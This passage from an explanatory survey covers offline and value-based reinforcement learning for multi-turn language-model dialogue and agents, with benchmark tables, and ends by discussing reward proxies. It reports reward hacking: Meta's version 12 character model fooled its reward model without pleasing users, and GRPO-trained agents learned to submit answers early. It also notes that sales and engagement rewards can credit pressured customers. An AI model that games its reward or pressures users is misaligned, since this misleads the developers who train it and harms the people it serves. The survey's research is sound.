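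The support recordings show the effect, if each expert's repair counts as a single action. They contain 100 calm customers, including the 80 whom the friendly expert calmed. Twenty received the technical expert's repair, worth 0.9, and 80 received the friendly expert's, worth 0.1. At τ = 0.5, V for a calm customer is 0.26. Chatting first is then worth at most 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the model goes straight to the repair. At τ = 0.9, V is the solution of

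0.9 × 20 × (0.9 − V) = 0.1 × 80 × (V − 0.1),

which is 0.65. Chatting is now worth at least 0.54, well above 0.3, so the model chats first.

Q learns from an ordinary squared error, which averages over what users might say. The lopsided loss is applied only afterwards, when V is fitted to Q, and it gives more weight to the higher Q-values. Because the averaging has already been done, a higher Q-value reflects a better response rather than a lucky reply from the user.

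A further term makes Q conservative:

−α · log( e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)) ),

where a is the recorded token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This is the usual next-token loss with Q-values in place of the model's normal outputs. It raises the recorded token's value relative to all others. The training targets don't need this term, but text generation does, because a language model gives some probability even to tokens that the recordings never contain.

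Finally, ILQL combines these values with a base model π_β, fine-tuned to imitate the recordings:

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp(β·(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

A larger β moves the model further from the base model here, the opposite of its effect in the RLHF objective. At β = 4, the probability of a token with an advantage of 0.3 rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to that of a token with an advantage of −0.2. Developers can change β without retraining. Snell and colleagues also tried training a separate policy towards these weights, but it scored slightly lower and was much more sensitive to its settings.

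### Results on pictures and Reddit comments

The main dialogue test is the picture-guessing game from Levine's essay. The model asks questions about a picture it can't see, and during testing another trained model answers them. The questioner loses a point for each turn until the conversation identifies the picture well enough. A second version of the reward also takes off 2 points whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", and a stricter version does so for a wider set of uninformative answers.

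| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all recordings | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best recordings | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values (τ = 0.5) | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

ILQL doesn't improve the standard reward, for which the recorded questions were already close to optimal. It helps when the developer wants the model to do something that the people in the recordings weren't trying to do. Most of the improvement comes from using value estimates at all, since the single-step version already avoids most penalties. Favouring the best recorded actions adds about 1 point under the strict penalty and a third of a point, less than two standard errors, under the yes/no penalty.

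Snell and colleagues built a harder test of stitching from the word game Wordle. In their data, the best strategy began with the same guesses as a bad strategy that was far more common. After those guesses, single-step value estimates were usually higher for the bad strategy, whereas ILQL's were higher for the best one. On realistic games reconstructed from Twitter posts, ILQL's lead was much smaller (it scored −2.13, against −2.23 for the single-step method), so ordinary data may seldom require much stitching.

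The Reddit test uses 4 million comments, and the model writes a single reply to each post or comment. An automatic filter gives toxic replies −10, moderately toxic ones −5 and others 0. ILQL and single-step values both averaged 0.0, while filtered fine-tuning, which trains only on the non-toxic comments, averaged −0.74. Snell and colleagues suggest that noisy labels explain the gap. If a borderline comment passes the filter by chance, filtered fine-tuning learns to imitate it, whereas a value function averages it with similar comments that failed. When they added noise to the labels, filtered fine-tuning fell to −1.61 and ILQL stayed at 0.0.

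Each reply earned a reward of 10 if a classifier expected it to receive positive upvotes. ILQL trained on real votes averaged 9.83, compared with 7.06 for filtered fine-tuning. Many of the comments were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you", which makes the result less impressive. Human raters couldn't reliably judge which comments would earn upvotes. The Reddit tasks also end after one reply, so they don't test planning across turns.

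In these experiments, token-level values made dialogue generation faster. A version of ILQL that assigned values to complete questions scored −5.89 under the yes/no penalty and took more than four times as long as token-level ILQL to produce a dialogue. It had to write several candidates and rank them, while token values can guide a single response as the model writes it. CHAI, which also ranks complete messages, matched token-level ILQL's score but took more than twice as long. ArCHer uses a turn-level critic so that reward information passes back through fewer steps, which suggests that the best level for learning values may differ from the best level for guiding generation.

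ILQL needs three networks during training and two when it generates text, and training takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. All the experiments used the smallest GPT-2.

### Storing values in the model's probabilities

Q-learning had a mixed record with language models, and plain fine-tuning on the same recordings often did better. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suspect that Q-learning wastes part of what the model learned in pretraining. ILQL estimates values with new output layers that start from random weights. These layers can use the model's internal representations but not the next-token probabilities it already produces. Their training targets also keep changing, because they depend on the network's own estimates.

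Q-SFT stores the values in the next-token probabilities instead, so it needs no new layer. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each recorded token a with a weight of 1. Q-SFT uses a weight w, which is the token's estimated Q-value, and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. Training maximises

w · log p(a|s) + Σ (1 − w)/(|A| − 1) · log p(a′|s),

where the sum covers every token other than a, and |A| is the size of the vocabulary. The weights make sense only if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, so the method assumes that developers have rescaled it. At w = 1 the formula becomes ordinary fine-tuning, which is why the change from pretraining is so gentle.

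The learned probability comes out close to the recorded probability times the value:

p(a|s) ≈ π_β(a|s) · Q(s, a).

For the calm customers, treating each repair as one token, the technical repair has a recorded probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.9, so p is about 0.18. The friendly expert's repair gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The remaining 0.74 is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, supplies π_β. Dividing by it recovers the Q-values, and the weight for the previous step is

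w = r + γ · max p(a′|s′)/π_β(a′|s′).

Here the largest ratio is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, which is the value of a calm customer in the stitching example.

Hong and colleagues prove that, with exact targets, p never exceeds the optimal Q-value, except for actions whose value is negligible. p is also at least π_β times that value. The method is therefore pessimistic by design. To generate text, it reweights the ordinary fine-tuned model's probabilities by exp(β·p).

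This pessimism is strongest for rare actions. If the friendly expert's repair worked for 30% of calm customers, its p would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, higher than the 0.18 of a repair that works three times as often. The reweighting would then favour the worse repair, whatever the value of β. Dividing p by π_β ranks the repairs correctly, but Q-SFT does this only to compute training targets.

The table shows average scores over 100 runs. Q-SFT, ILQL and fine-tuning used a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, and the prompted model was the much larger GPT-3.5.

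| Method | Twenty Questions | Wordle | Chess | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | −13.2 | −4.96 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning | −17.3 | −3.81 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| ILQL | −14.2 | −2.08 | 0.09 | – |
| ArCHer, offline version | – | – | – | 0.57 |
| Q-SFT | −13.1 | −2.11 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

In Twenty Questions, fine-tuning exactly matched the average score of the recordings, while Q-SFT needed about four fewer questions, clearly outperforming its training data. Q-SFT also did best on four of six kinds of simulated household task, while ILQL did worse than fine-tuning on four of the six.

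Chess and Wordle can't show whether Q-SFT preserves what a model learned in pretraining, because the models for those games started from random weights. Hong and colleagues tested this more directly by training on only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, so that the models had to rely more on their pretraining. Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL when both started from larger versions of GPT-2. This result fits the researchers' explanation, but it comes from one game, and GPT-3.5 played both sides in the recordings.

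### When the recordings lack a good strategy

Offline methods can't reliably find a strategy if no part of it appears in the data. If neither support expert had ever chatted with an upset customer, the recordings would contain no evidence that chatting helps. Researchers have therefore tried to fill such gaps with text from language models.

In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used synthetic conversations instead of recorded ones. They had GPT-3.5 invent users with different backgrounds and write conversations with them, some successful and some not. GPT-3.5 then revised the conversations so that users revealed their needs gradually. The researchers used ILQL to train a GPT-2 model on the revised conversations to teach concepts and recommend holiday activities.

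Twelve people preferred this small model to GPT-3.5 itself, which had been instructed to gather information first. They rated their satisfaction with the small model at 4.2 out of 5 for teaching and 4.1 for travel, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 tended to send long lists of questions, while the trained model asked one at a time. With 50 simulated travellers, the two models eventually found the right activity about equally often (86% and 82%), but the trained model's first suggestion was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

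To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained models to imitate the same imagined conversations. On the teaching task, satisfaction was 3.7 with reinforcement learning, 1.8 with imitation and 1.6 with imitation of only the successful conversations. The gap is large, but the researchers chose situations in which they expected imitation to fail, used only three openings per task and played the difficult users themselves. Imagined users also have the same problem as simulated ones, since the model learns from GPT-3.5's predictions of how people respond.

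In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) rewrite parts of real conversations. Their main dataset contains 1,017 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. A language model reads a whole dialogue, including how it ended, and suggests a better response at some earlier point. A second model, fine-tuned on the human dialogues, writes a new continuation, and a third estimates the resulting donation. The researchers then use ILQL to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the original and rewritten dialogues.

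A response that would have worked is easier to identify once the other person's objections are known, but a deployed model won't know them in advance. The method partly allows for this, because the continuation model is given only the conversation up to and including the new response. A reply written to suit one sceptical person therefore has to work on whichever person the continuation model simulates.

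In tests with 15 people, the trained model raised an average of $0.57 per conversation. A model fine-tuned on the best of the same enlarged dataset raised $0.35, and one trained with ILQL on wholly imagined dialogues raised $0.52. Donations varied too much for either gap to be conclusive. In 400 conversations per model with GPT-3.5 playing the users, the averages differed clearly, at $0.85, $0.51 and $0.64 respectively, but half of those users had instructions to be unfriendly or sceptical.

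## How do value-based methods compare with the alternatives on multi-turn tasks?

ILQL, Q-SFT and ArCHer all did well in their designers' own tests. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for comparing training methods on the same eight multi-turn tasks. Five are text games: a maze, a navigation game, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are dialogues: Twenty Questions; Guess My City, in which the model asks open questions to find out where the other speaker comes from; and Car Dealer, in which it tries to sell a car at a high price. Programs run the games, and language models play the other speaker in the dialogues. Each task comes with recorded games or conversations, from about 1,200 for the maze to a million for Wordle.

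The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They compared plain imitation, imitation of only the most successful recordings, ILQL, Monte Carlo returns and PPO. The Monte Carlo method trains a network to predict the return that followed each recorded token, then shifts the imitation model towards tokens with high predicted returns. PPO learned online from up to 100,000 new samples. In the table, 0 is the worst possible score, 50 is the average of the recordings and 100 is the best possible.

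| Task | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Navigation, location shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Navigation, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
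| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL has the best score in four rows, PPO has it in three, and the method that uses Monte Carlo returns has it in all three dialogue tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning beat imitation across all tasks. That conclusion is too strong for PPO, which did worse than filtered imitation in Twenty Questions, Car Dealer and the maze with the position hidden.

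Monte Carlo returns did best on the dialogues, which is surprising because only ILQL can combine good steps from different recordings. The researchers suggest that temporal-difference learning is harder to scale to complex language. Differences in the recordings may also help explain the result. For the games, the researchers mixed near-optimal play with bad moves, which left plenty of good steps to combine. For the two guessing dialogues, one pair of GPT-2 models generated all 100,000 conversations, so there was probably less variety to draw on.

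The benchmark appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, but the scores above are out of date. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and in 2023 GPT-4 already did better than every trained model at Twenty Questions (95.7) and Guess My City (92.3) after seeing only a few examples, though it scored 0 at chess.

### When should offline reinforcement learning beat imitation?

In a 2022 theoretical analysis, Kumar, Hong and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning improves most on imitation when the recordings contain many mistakes, or when a long task depends on a few critical decisions and allows variation at the other steps. They found imitation hard to beat when an expert made the recordings and most steps require a precise choice.

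When the recorded games contain mistakes, value functions have an advantage even over imitating only the winning games, because bad moves sometimes win by luck. Suppose that half of 100 recorded players start a guessing game by naming a city and win 10% of the time, while the other half start with a question and win 40% of the time. Plain imitation copies the even split and wins 25% of games. Filtered imitation copies only the 25 winning games, 20 of which began with a question, so it starts with a question 80% of the time and wins 34%. A value-based method learns the average result of each opening, always starts with a question, and wins 40%.

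On the dialogue tasks, Monte Carlo returns scored highest, followed by filtered imitation and then plain imitation. Monte Carlo returns beat filtered imitation on all ten versions of the tasks. Filtering even hurt performance in the endgames, where a player can play badly and still beat a weak opponent.

The evidence on critical decisions is less clear. In chess, where one careless move can lose a game of more than 40 moves, no method matched the average result in the recorded games. That fits the theory, but GPT-2 may have been too weak at chess for any method to help. The benchmark also has no expert-only recordings, so it can't test the case where imitation should do best.

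### Offline training in 2026

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) returns to Twenty Questions and Car Dealer with GPT-2, and adds an online shopping task for models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. It tests the models on types of object, makes of car and classes of product missing from the main training data.

This time, with plentiful data, ILQL scored slightly higher than Monte Carlo returns in both dialogues, 2.60 to 2.22 in Twenty Questions and 35.3 to 32.3 in Car Dealer. On the shopping task, the 8B model did better with Monte Carlo returns. With about a tenth of the data, ILQL fell to 0.38 in Twenty Questions and Monte Carlo returns fell to 1.01. Which method does better therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

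The study mainly tested whether invented conversations can make up for a shortage of real ones. The researchers took the first two steps of a recorded conversation and had the model they were about to train write both sides of the rest. Adding these conversations without selection lowered the average score in five of seven settings with ILQL and three of seven with Monte Carlo returns, though many of the differences were small.

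BOOST gives each conversation its own weight. It trains the model on the weighted mixture, checks the result on a small set of real conversations, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error there. With little data, the Monte Carlo score in Car Dealer was 26.7 from recordings alone, 31.1 with unweighted synthetic conversations, 36.3 with weighted recordings, and 40.9 with BOOST. BOOST was best in all eight settings with little data, but in only three of six with more data.

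Part of this gain may come from better data instead of better weights. Unlike the unweighted versions, BOOST also trained the model directly on the small set of real conversations, which covered the same categories as the test. The study shows how to improve value-based training, but it has no imitation or PPO baseline, so it can't show whether value-based training is preferable to those methods.

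Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, used a policy gradient method, RLOO, for offline training rather than a value-based method. They trained on 8,321 recorded solutions to 609 programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and negative rewards for various failures. RLOO compared four solutions to each problem. Training took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on one GPU. The share of simple Python problems solved rose by 48% for a 0.5B Qwen model and 15% for a 7B one.

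They gave two reasons for avoiding Q-learning. First, language models have already learned from human-written code, so human solutions should resemble what the model would write itself, and a policy gradient can use them almost as if they were fresh samples. Second, they cited reports of instability when a language model generates text from learned values, and thought a policy trained directly would be easier to diagnose. They did not run Q-learning for comparison. Each problem called for a single response, so there were no later turns for a value function to predict.

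The policy gradient was also unstable. The 0.5B model peaked after four passes through the data and solved nothing by the seventh, and models of every family and size collapsed in a similar way. The researchers traced this to the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens, whose variance stayed below 0.12 in stable runs but exceeded 3,000 in some that collapsed. The stable runs used low learning rates and barely improved. The researchers recommend stopping training before the variance grows too large.

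The training objective may be the cause. For a token with probability p, raising the model's raw score for that token by a small amount changes log p by (1 − p) times as much. Training therefore pushes a good token up less as p approaches 1, but pushes a bad token down harder as p approaches 0. In online training, the model soon stops producing the bad token, so it drops out of the data. In a fixed dataset, the token reappears on every pass, and this objective has no clipping or KL penalty to limit the damage.

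Recordings from real software often have no reward at all. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, had a 32B Qwen3 model explore GitHub, Notion and a PostgreSQL database, which produced about 8,500 recordings of tool use. Many runs failed at their original task but still achieved something. AgentBrew therefore has a language model look at what happened and write a new instruction I that the recording does fulfil. Each action then gets a credit:

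w_t = log π_ref(I | actions and results up to t) − log π_ref(I | actions and results up to t − 1).

If seeing an action and its result makes the instruction ten times as probable, the credit is log 10, or about 2.3. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero, rescales the rest and uses them as weights for imitation.

| Training | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
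| Imitation | 14.2% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Filtered imitation | 17.8% | 0% | 19.0% |
| AgentBrew | 21.4% | 14.2% | 23.8% |

Lyu and colleagues report an average gain of 8.7 percentage points over the untrained model. The spacing between scores implies about 77 test tasks in all, so the gain is roughly eight more tasks solved. Filtered imitation failed on Notion because the judge model rejected nearly all the recordings. AgentBrew could still learn from useful steps in failed runs without a value function, although learning from such steps is one of the main arguments for using one. It credits an action for how much it reveals about the task, which may differ from how much the action helped.

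In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) also used weighted imitation to train a small controller that determines when an unchanged language model retrieves information, checks its work, revises or submits. Every decision in a run gets the weight e^(A/β), where A is the run's score minus the average score for the same task. They report a gain of 18.2 points on a version of some customer-service tasks, but they tested only 20 tasks and used the same scoring procedure for both the training rewards and the final results.

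### Why many turns are harder than one long answer

Most work on agents trains online, because a program can often run the task and check the result. The main difficulty is then credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem. An answer to a hard competition problem may contain 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in a single turn, while an agent repairing software may use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 20 to more than 100 turns. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, a method such as GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the bad call.

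Besides being long, multi-turn tasks can be hard to restart partway through. Developers can restart a mathematical solution from any half-finished text, but after a web request or a command, a page may have changed or a file may have moved, so the text may no longer match the environment. To try another action fairly, the developer has to restore the whole environment.

An agent also sees only part of that environment. It may call the wrong tool because it reasoned badly or because it lacked the information to choose correctly, and the final reward doesn't distinguish the two. Its actions also vary in importance, from choosing a plan to formatting a result. A checker can often verify a line of algebra in isolation, but nobody can tell whether a search query was useful until the results arrive.

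### Critics for long agent tasks

These difficulties make the value of each intermediate state more useful to know but harder to learn. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested the critics that PPO trains on household tasks and online shopping. They sampled several actions from the same point in a run, continued each one several times, and checked whether the critic's ranking of the actions matched the results. The critic was less accurate for decisions further from the end of the run, and close to guessing for the most distant ones.

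Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts the probability p_t of eventual success. An action that raises this probability gets positive credit:

A_success = (p_{t+1} − p_t) + λ·(p_{t+2} − p_{t+1}) + …

SCALE adds this to the usual advantage, with a weight that depends on how reliable the predictions are. The weight is zero if the predictions are no better than always predicting the average success rate. The table shows success rates for a 7B Qwen2.5 model. BEACON, one of the baselines, has no critic and assigns credit using milestones within a task.

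| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) | Shopping (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.4% | 24.0% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| BEACON | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | 97.4% | 66.5% | 83.8% |

SCALE beats GRPO by 17 to 20 points but BEACON by only 2 to 4. Most of the advantage over GRPO therefore seems to come from giving different steps different credit, which doesn't require a critic. SCALE's success predictions also account for only part of its improvement over PPO. On a tool-use test with an 8B model, SCALE scored 51.75 with these predictions and 43.25 without them, while PPO scored 36.25.

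Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, improve the critic by collecting more evidence where it is most likely to be wrong. Their agents periodically replace a long history with a summary, and each summary provides a point from which training can restart. FOCUS estimates how much another continuation from each point would reduce the critic's error, and continues from the point where it expects the largest reduction. It then combines the critic's estimate V with the average result G of n continuations:

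Ṽ = (V + n·G)/(1 + n).

If the critic predicts 0.5 and three continuations average 0.9, the new estimate Ṽ is 0.8. The advantage of each stretch between summaries is the change in Ṽ plus any reward. This calculation corresponds to λ = 0, so the method depends heavily on accurate estimates.

The experiments compared FOCUS with GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, searching a large collection of documents, and finding the file that a software repair needs to change. VinePPO has no critic, so it generates its extra continuations without trying to locate a critic's errors.

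| Method | Legal reasoning (DeonticBench), 9B | Document search (BrowseComp-Plus), 9B | File search (LocBench), 9B | Legal reasoning, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.9% | 29.7% | 62.1% | 73.4% |
| GRPO | 52.4% | 48.2% | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| VinePPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| FOCUS | 56.5% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 76.3% |

FOCUS's clearest gain is 7.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 12.1. The intervals for file search and for the 27B model include zero. All three methods had the same limit on generated text per training step, but FOCUS also had to train and run a critic. Choosing the restart points at random lowered accuracy on legal reasoning from 56.5% to 52.7%, about the same as GRPO's, so having a critic was not enough by itself to improve on GRPO.

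Late in training, GRPO's agents also made far fewer tool calls on all three benchmarks, and increasingly submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they still had documents to read. Jiang and colleagues suspect this happens because GRPO gives equal credit to every action in a run, so when a run succeeds despite submitting too early, GRPO rewards the early submission too.

*Li²SAO* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that critics help more over several turns. Bai, Wang and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, once with a single written answer and once with several rounds of Python code. On single answers, GRPO led a critic-based method by 11.1 points after 200 steps and by 1.7 after 500. With code, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but the critic-based method led by 1.4 after 500.

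The early deficit came from an untrained critic. On the coding version, its predictions were at first much worse than always predicting the average return, and they took about 36 steps to match that baseline. Bai and colleagues therefore start with GRPO's group comparisons, train the critic in the background, and switch to it once it is accurate enough. The 1.4-point lead is small, but the reversal between one turn and several is what one would expect if critics are most useful for assigning credit across turns.

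### What do developers use for multi-turn agents?

GRPO and its relatives are the usual baseline in this research, but at least one large model was trained with a critic instead. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The two lead researchers did the work as interns at Z.AI, which develops GLM.

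Their main reason was that some agent runs take far longer than others, and GRPO can't use any run in a group until the slowest one finishes. By then the policy has changed, so the early runs are out of date. SAO runs each task once and trains on that run immediately. It needs a critic because it has no group average to compare the run against. A critic also suits tasks that occur only once, as they do with a real user.

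On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, a 30B Qwen3 model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO, which solved about 14 more repairs than GRPO. On a mathematics competition, ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% before its training collapsed. GRPO reached 93.5% with a rule that ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. SAO reached 97.3% with the same rule, so most of its improvement over ordinary GRPO came from the rule.

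The critic also took considerable work to train. Hou and colleagues first trained it on a large set of examples, then updated it twice for every update of the policy and froze part of the network to keep it stable. When they tried VAPO, the earlier critic-based method from ByteDance, it collapsed. A critic the same size as the policy also roughly doubles training memory.

Jiang and colleagues write that large-scale training is shifting towards learned values, but SAO is their only example. GLM-5.2 shows that a critic can work at this scale, but a general shift among laboratories would be stronger evidence for value-based methods.

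### Why pure Q-learning is still rare

SAO, SCALE and FOCUS all learn values, but they use them to guide a policy gradient instead of deriving the policy from a Q-function. They therefore tolerate a poor critic better than Q-learning does. SCALE can ignore unreliable predictions and Li²SAO can wait until the critic improves, whereas a Q-learning policy depends entirely on its Q-function.

Q-learning also usually makes less use of pretraining than a policy gradient, which adjusts the model's next-token probabilities directly. Q-SFT reduces this problem, but Q-SFT and ILQL both need extra networks, and instability adds further compute because developers have to repeat failed runs.

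Perhaps the most important reason is that developers of coding and search agents seldom need old recordings. If a program can run the task and check the answer, the developer can let the current model try again.

Conversations with people lack these conveniences. FOCUS returns to an earlier state and tries something else, which is possible with a saved copy of a computer environment but not with a customer. The tests of critics above all used software, games, documents or problems with known answers, so they do not show that online policy gradients would also be the best choice for learning from human conversations, where recordings are plentiful and experiments are slow.

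Offline methods also have trouble with multi-turn tasks, because people's choices often depend on things the transcript omits. Zhang proves that this can make it impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a support worker hears whether each caller is angry, offers refunds to the angry half and repairs to the calm half, and satisfies everyone. Refunds might satisfy all callers and repairs only the calm ones, in which case a model that can't hear anger should always offer refunds. Or repairs might satisfy all callers and refunds only the angry ones, in which case it should always offer repairs. The transcripts would be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help.

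## What should be rewarded in a long interaction?

All the methods so far need a reward to predict or maximise, but for most conversations with people, no program can check whether they went well. Developers therefore pick something they can measure and hope it tracks how much the conversation helped the user.

| Reward | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the finished conversation | The overall impression of a user or judge | Hides which turn mattered, and often comes before the outcome is known |
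| Sum or mean of per-turn scores | The quality of each reply | Repeats the reward model's errors at every turn |
| Task success | Whether the model reached a set goal | Arrives late, and the goal may not be the user's |
| Engagement | How long people talk and whether they return | Users may also leave because their problem is solved |
| Reactions such as a "love" button | Strong approval of one message | Rare, and favours a warm tone |
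| Judgement after the consequences | Whether the advice worked | Slow to collect, and some harms stay hidden |

### How well can anyone predict satisfaction?

The most direct option is to ask users to rate the whole conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single rating can hide the few turns that shaped the user's experience. Ratings of individual turns would show which ones mattered, but users seldom give them, so developers need a model that predicts them.

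Wang and colleagues tested such predictions on 6,474 chatbot replies, which 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips or a course of study. Language models given no information about the user produced scores that correlated with the real ratings at 0.13 to 0.21. A model given a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Reusing a score from the same user's history gave a correlation of 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from information about how generously each person rates.

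Even the full transcript and a user's history only partly reveal how satisfied the user is, so predicted satisfaction is a weak proxy to train on.

### Task success and the cost of waiting

Rewarding task success avoids having to guess how the user feels. In *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, the first version of the IterPO work, Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) propose this for an assistant that suggests messages to a company's sales staff. The reward is 1 when the customer buys something or shares contact details, and 0 at every other turn. This is easy to record, but it measures the company's goal, so a sale counts as a success even if the customer was pressured into buying the wrong product.

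In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with simulated users, such as booking a trip around preferences that the user reveals only when asked. The environments give partial rewards as the model makes progress. Training collapsed when each turn received credit only for its own reward, because a useful question brings no reward when the model asks it. Training worked better when they scored the whole conversation and gave every turn the same credit.

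They also compared a plain sum of the rewards with a discounted one. The choice can change which response wins. Suppose a travel assistant can book an acceptable hotel at once, for a reward of 0.7, or ask two questions and book the ideal hotel on the third turn, for a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ, the second option is worth γ²:

| γ | Book at once | Ask two questions first |
|---|---|---|
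| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The two options are equal at γ ≈ 0.84. A developer who sets γ to 0.8 in effect assumes that users would accept a hotel 36% worse to avoid two questions. Any value of γ implies a similar assumption, though few developers would state it openly.

In the UserRL experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.565 on eight tasks when trained with discounted scores and 0.508 when trained with plain sums. For a 4B model, the averages were 0.527 and 0.466. The tests did not discount scores, so discounting in training helped the models succeed more often as well as sooner.

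Discounting probably helped by breaking ties between conversations. If all eight sampled conversations solve a task, their plain sums are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them, whereas discounted scores are still higher for the faster ones. Qian and colleagues think that discounted scores better reflect the value of intermediate steps, but every turn in a conversation received the same credit under both schemes, so discounting could only change how whole conversations ranked against each other.

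### Engagement

Companies that run chatbots for entertainment often measure success by how much people use them. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early system at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters. They assumed that people who enjoy a conversation will talk longer and come back. The chatbot, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, wrote four responses at each turn, and a small reward model picked the one to send. The reward model had learned from recorded conversations which responses users liked, without hand labelling.

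In a 30-day test on new users, the team compared three definitions of a good response. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| A response counts as good if the user ... | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

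The definition that lengthened conversations most also increased retention the least. The two retention figures differ by 12.6 points, with a stated error of about 4.5 points on each. Conversation length is therefore a poor proxy even for retention, another form of engagement, and neither measure shows whether the conversations helped users.

The first definition also counts the last response before a user leaves as a failure. That may be reasonable for a chatbot playing a fictional character, but a user who asks an assistant how to fix a printer will normally leave to follow the instructions.

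Meta pursued engagement on a larger scale with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch. Week-long randomised tests measured how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions improved both measures, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

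Meta achieved this without multi-turn training. It trained the model to generate only the last response in fixed, recent conversations, and the main reward came from annotators who judged which of two responses was more engaging. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would reply within ten minutes, but found these signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. They used two of them only to select training examples.

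Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, regular use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to produce responses that scored well with the reward model but did not appeal to people, and the team now aims to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

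### The "love" button

Users of Meta's AI assistant can mark a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this "love" reaction as a reward partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of loved messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that persuading people to press the button more often would bring them back.

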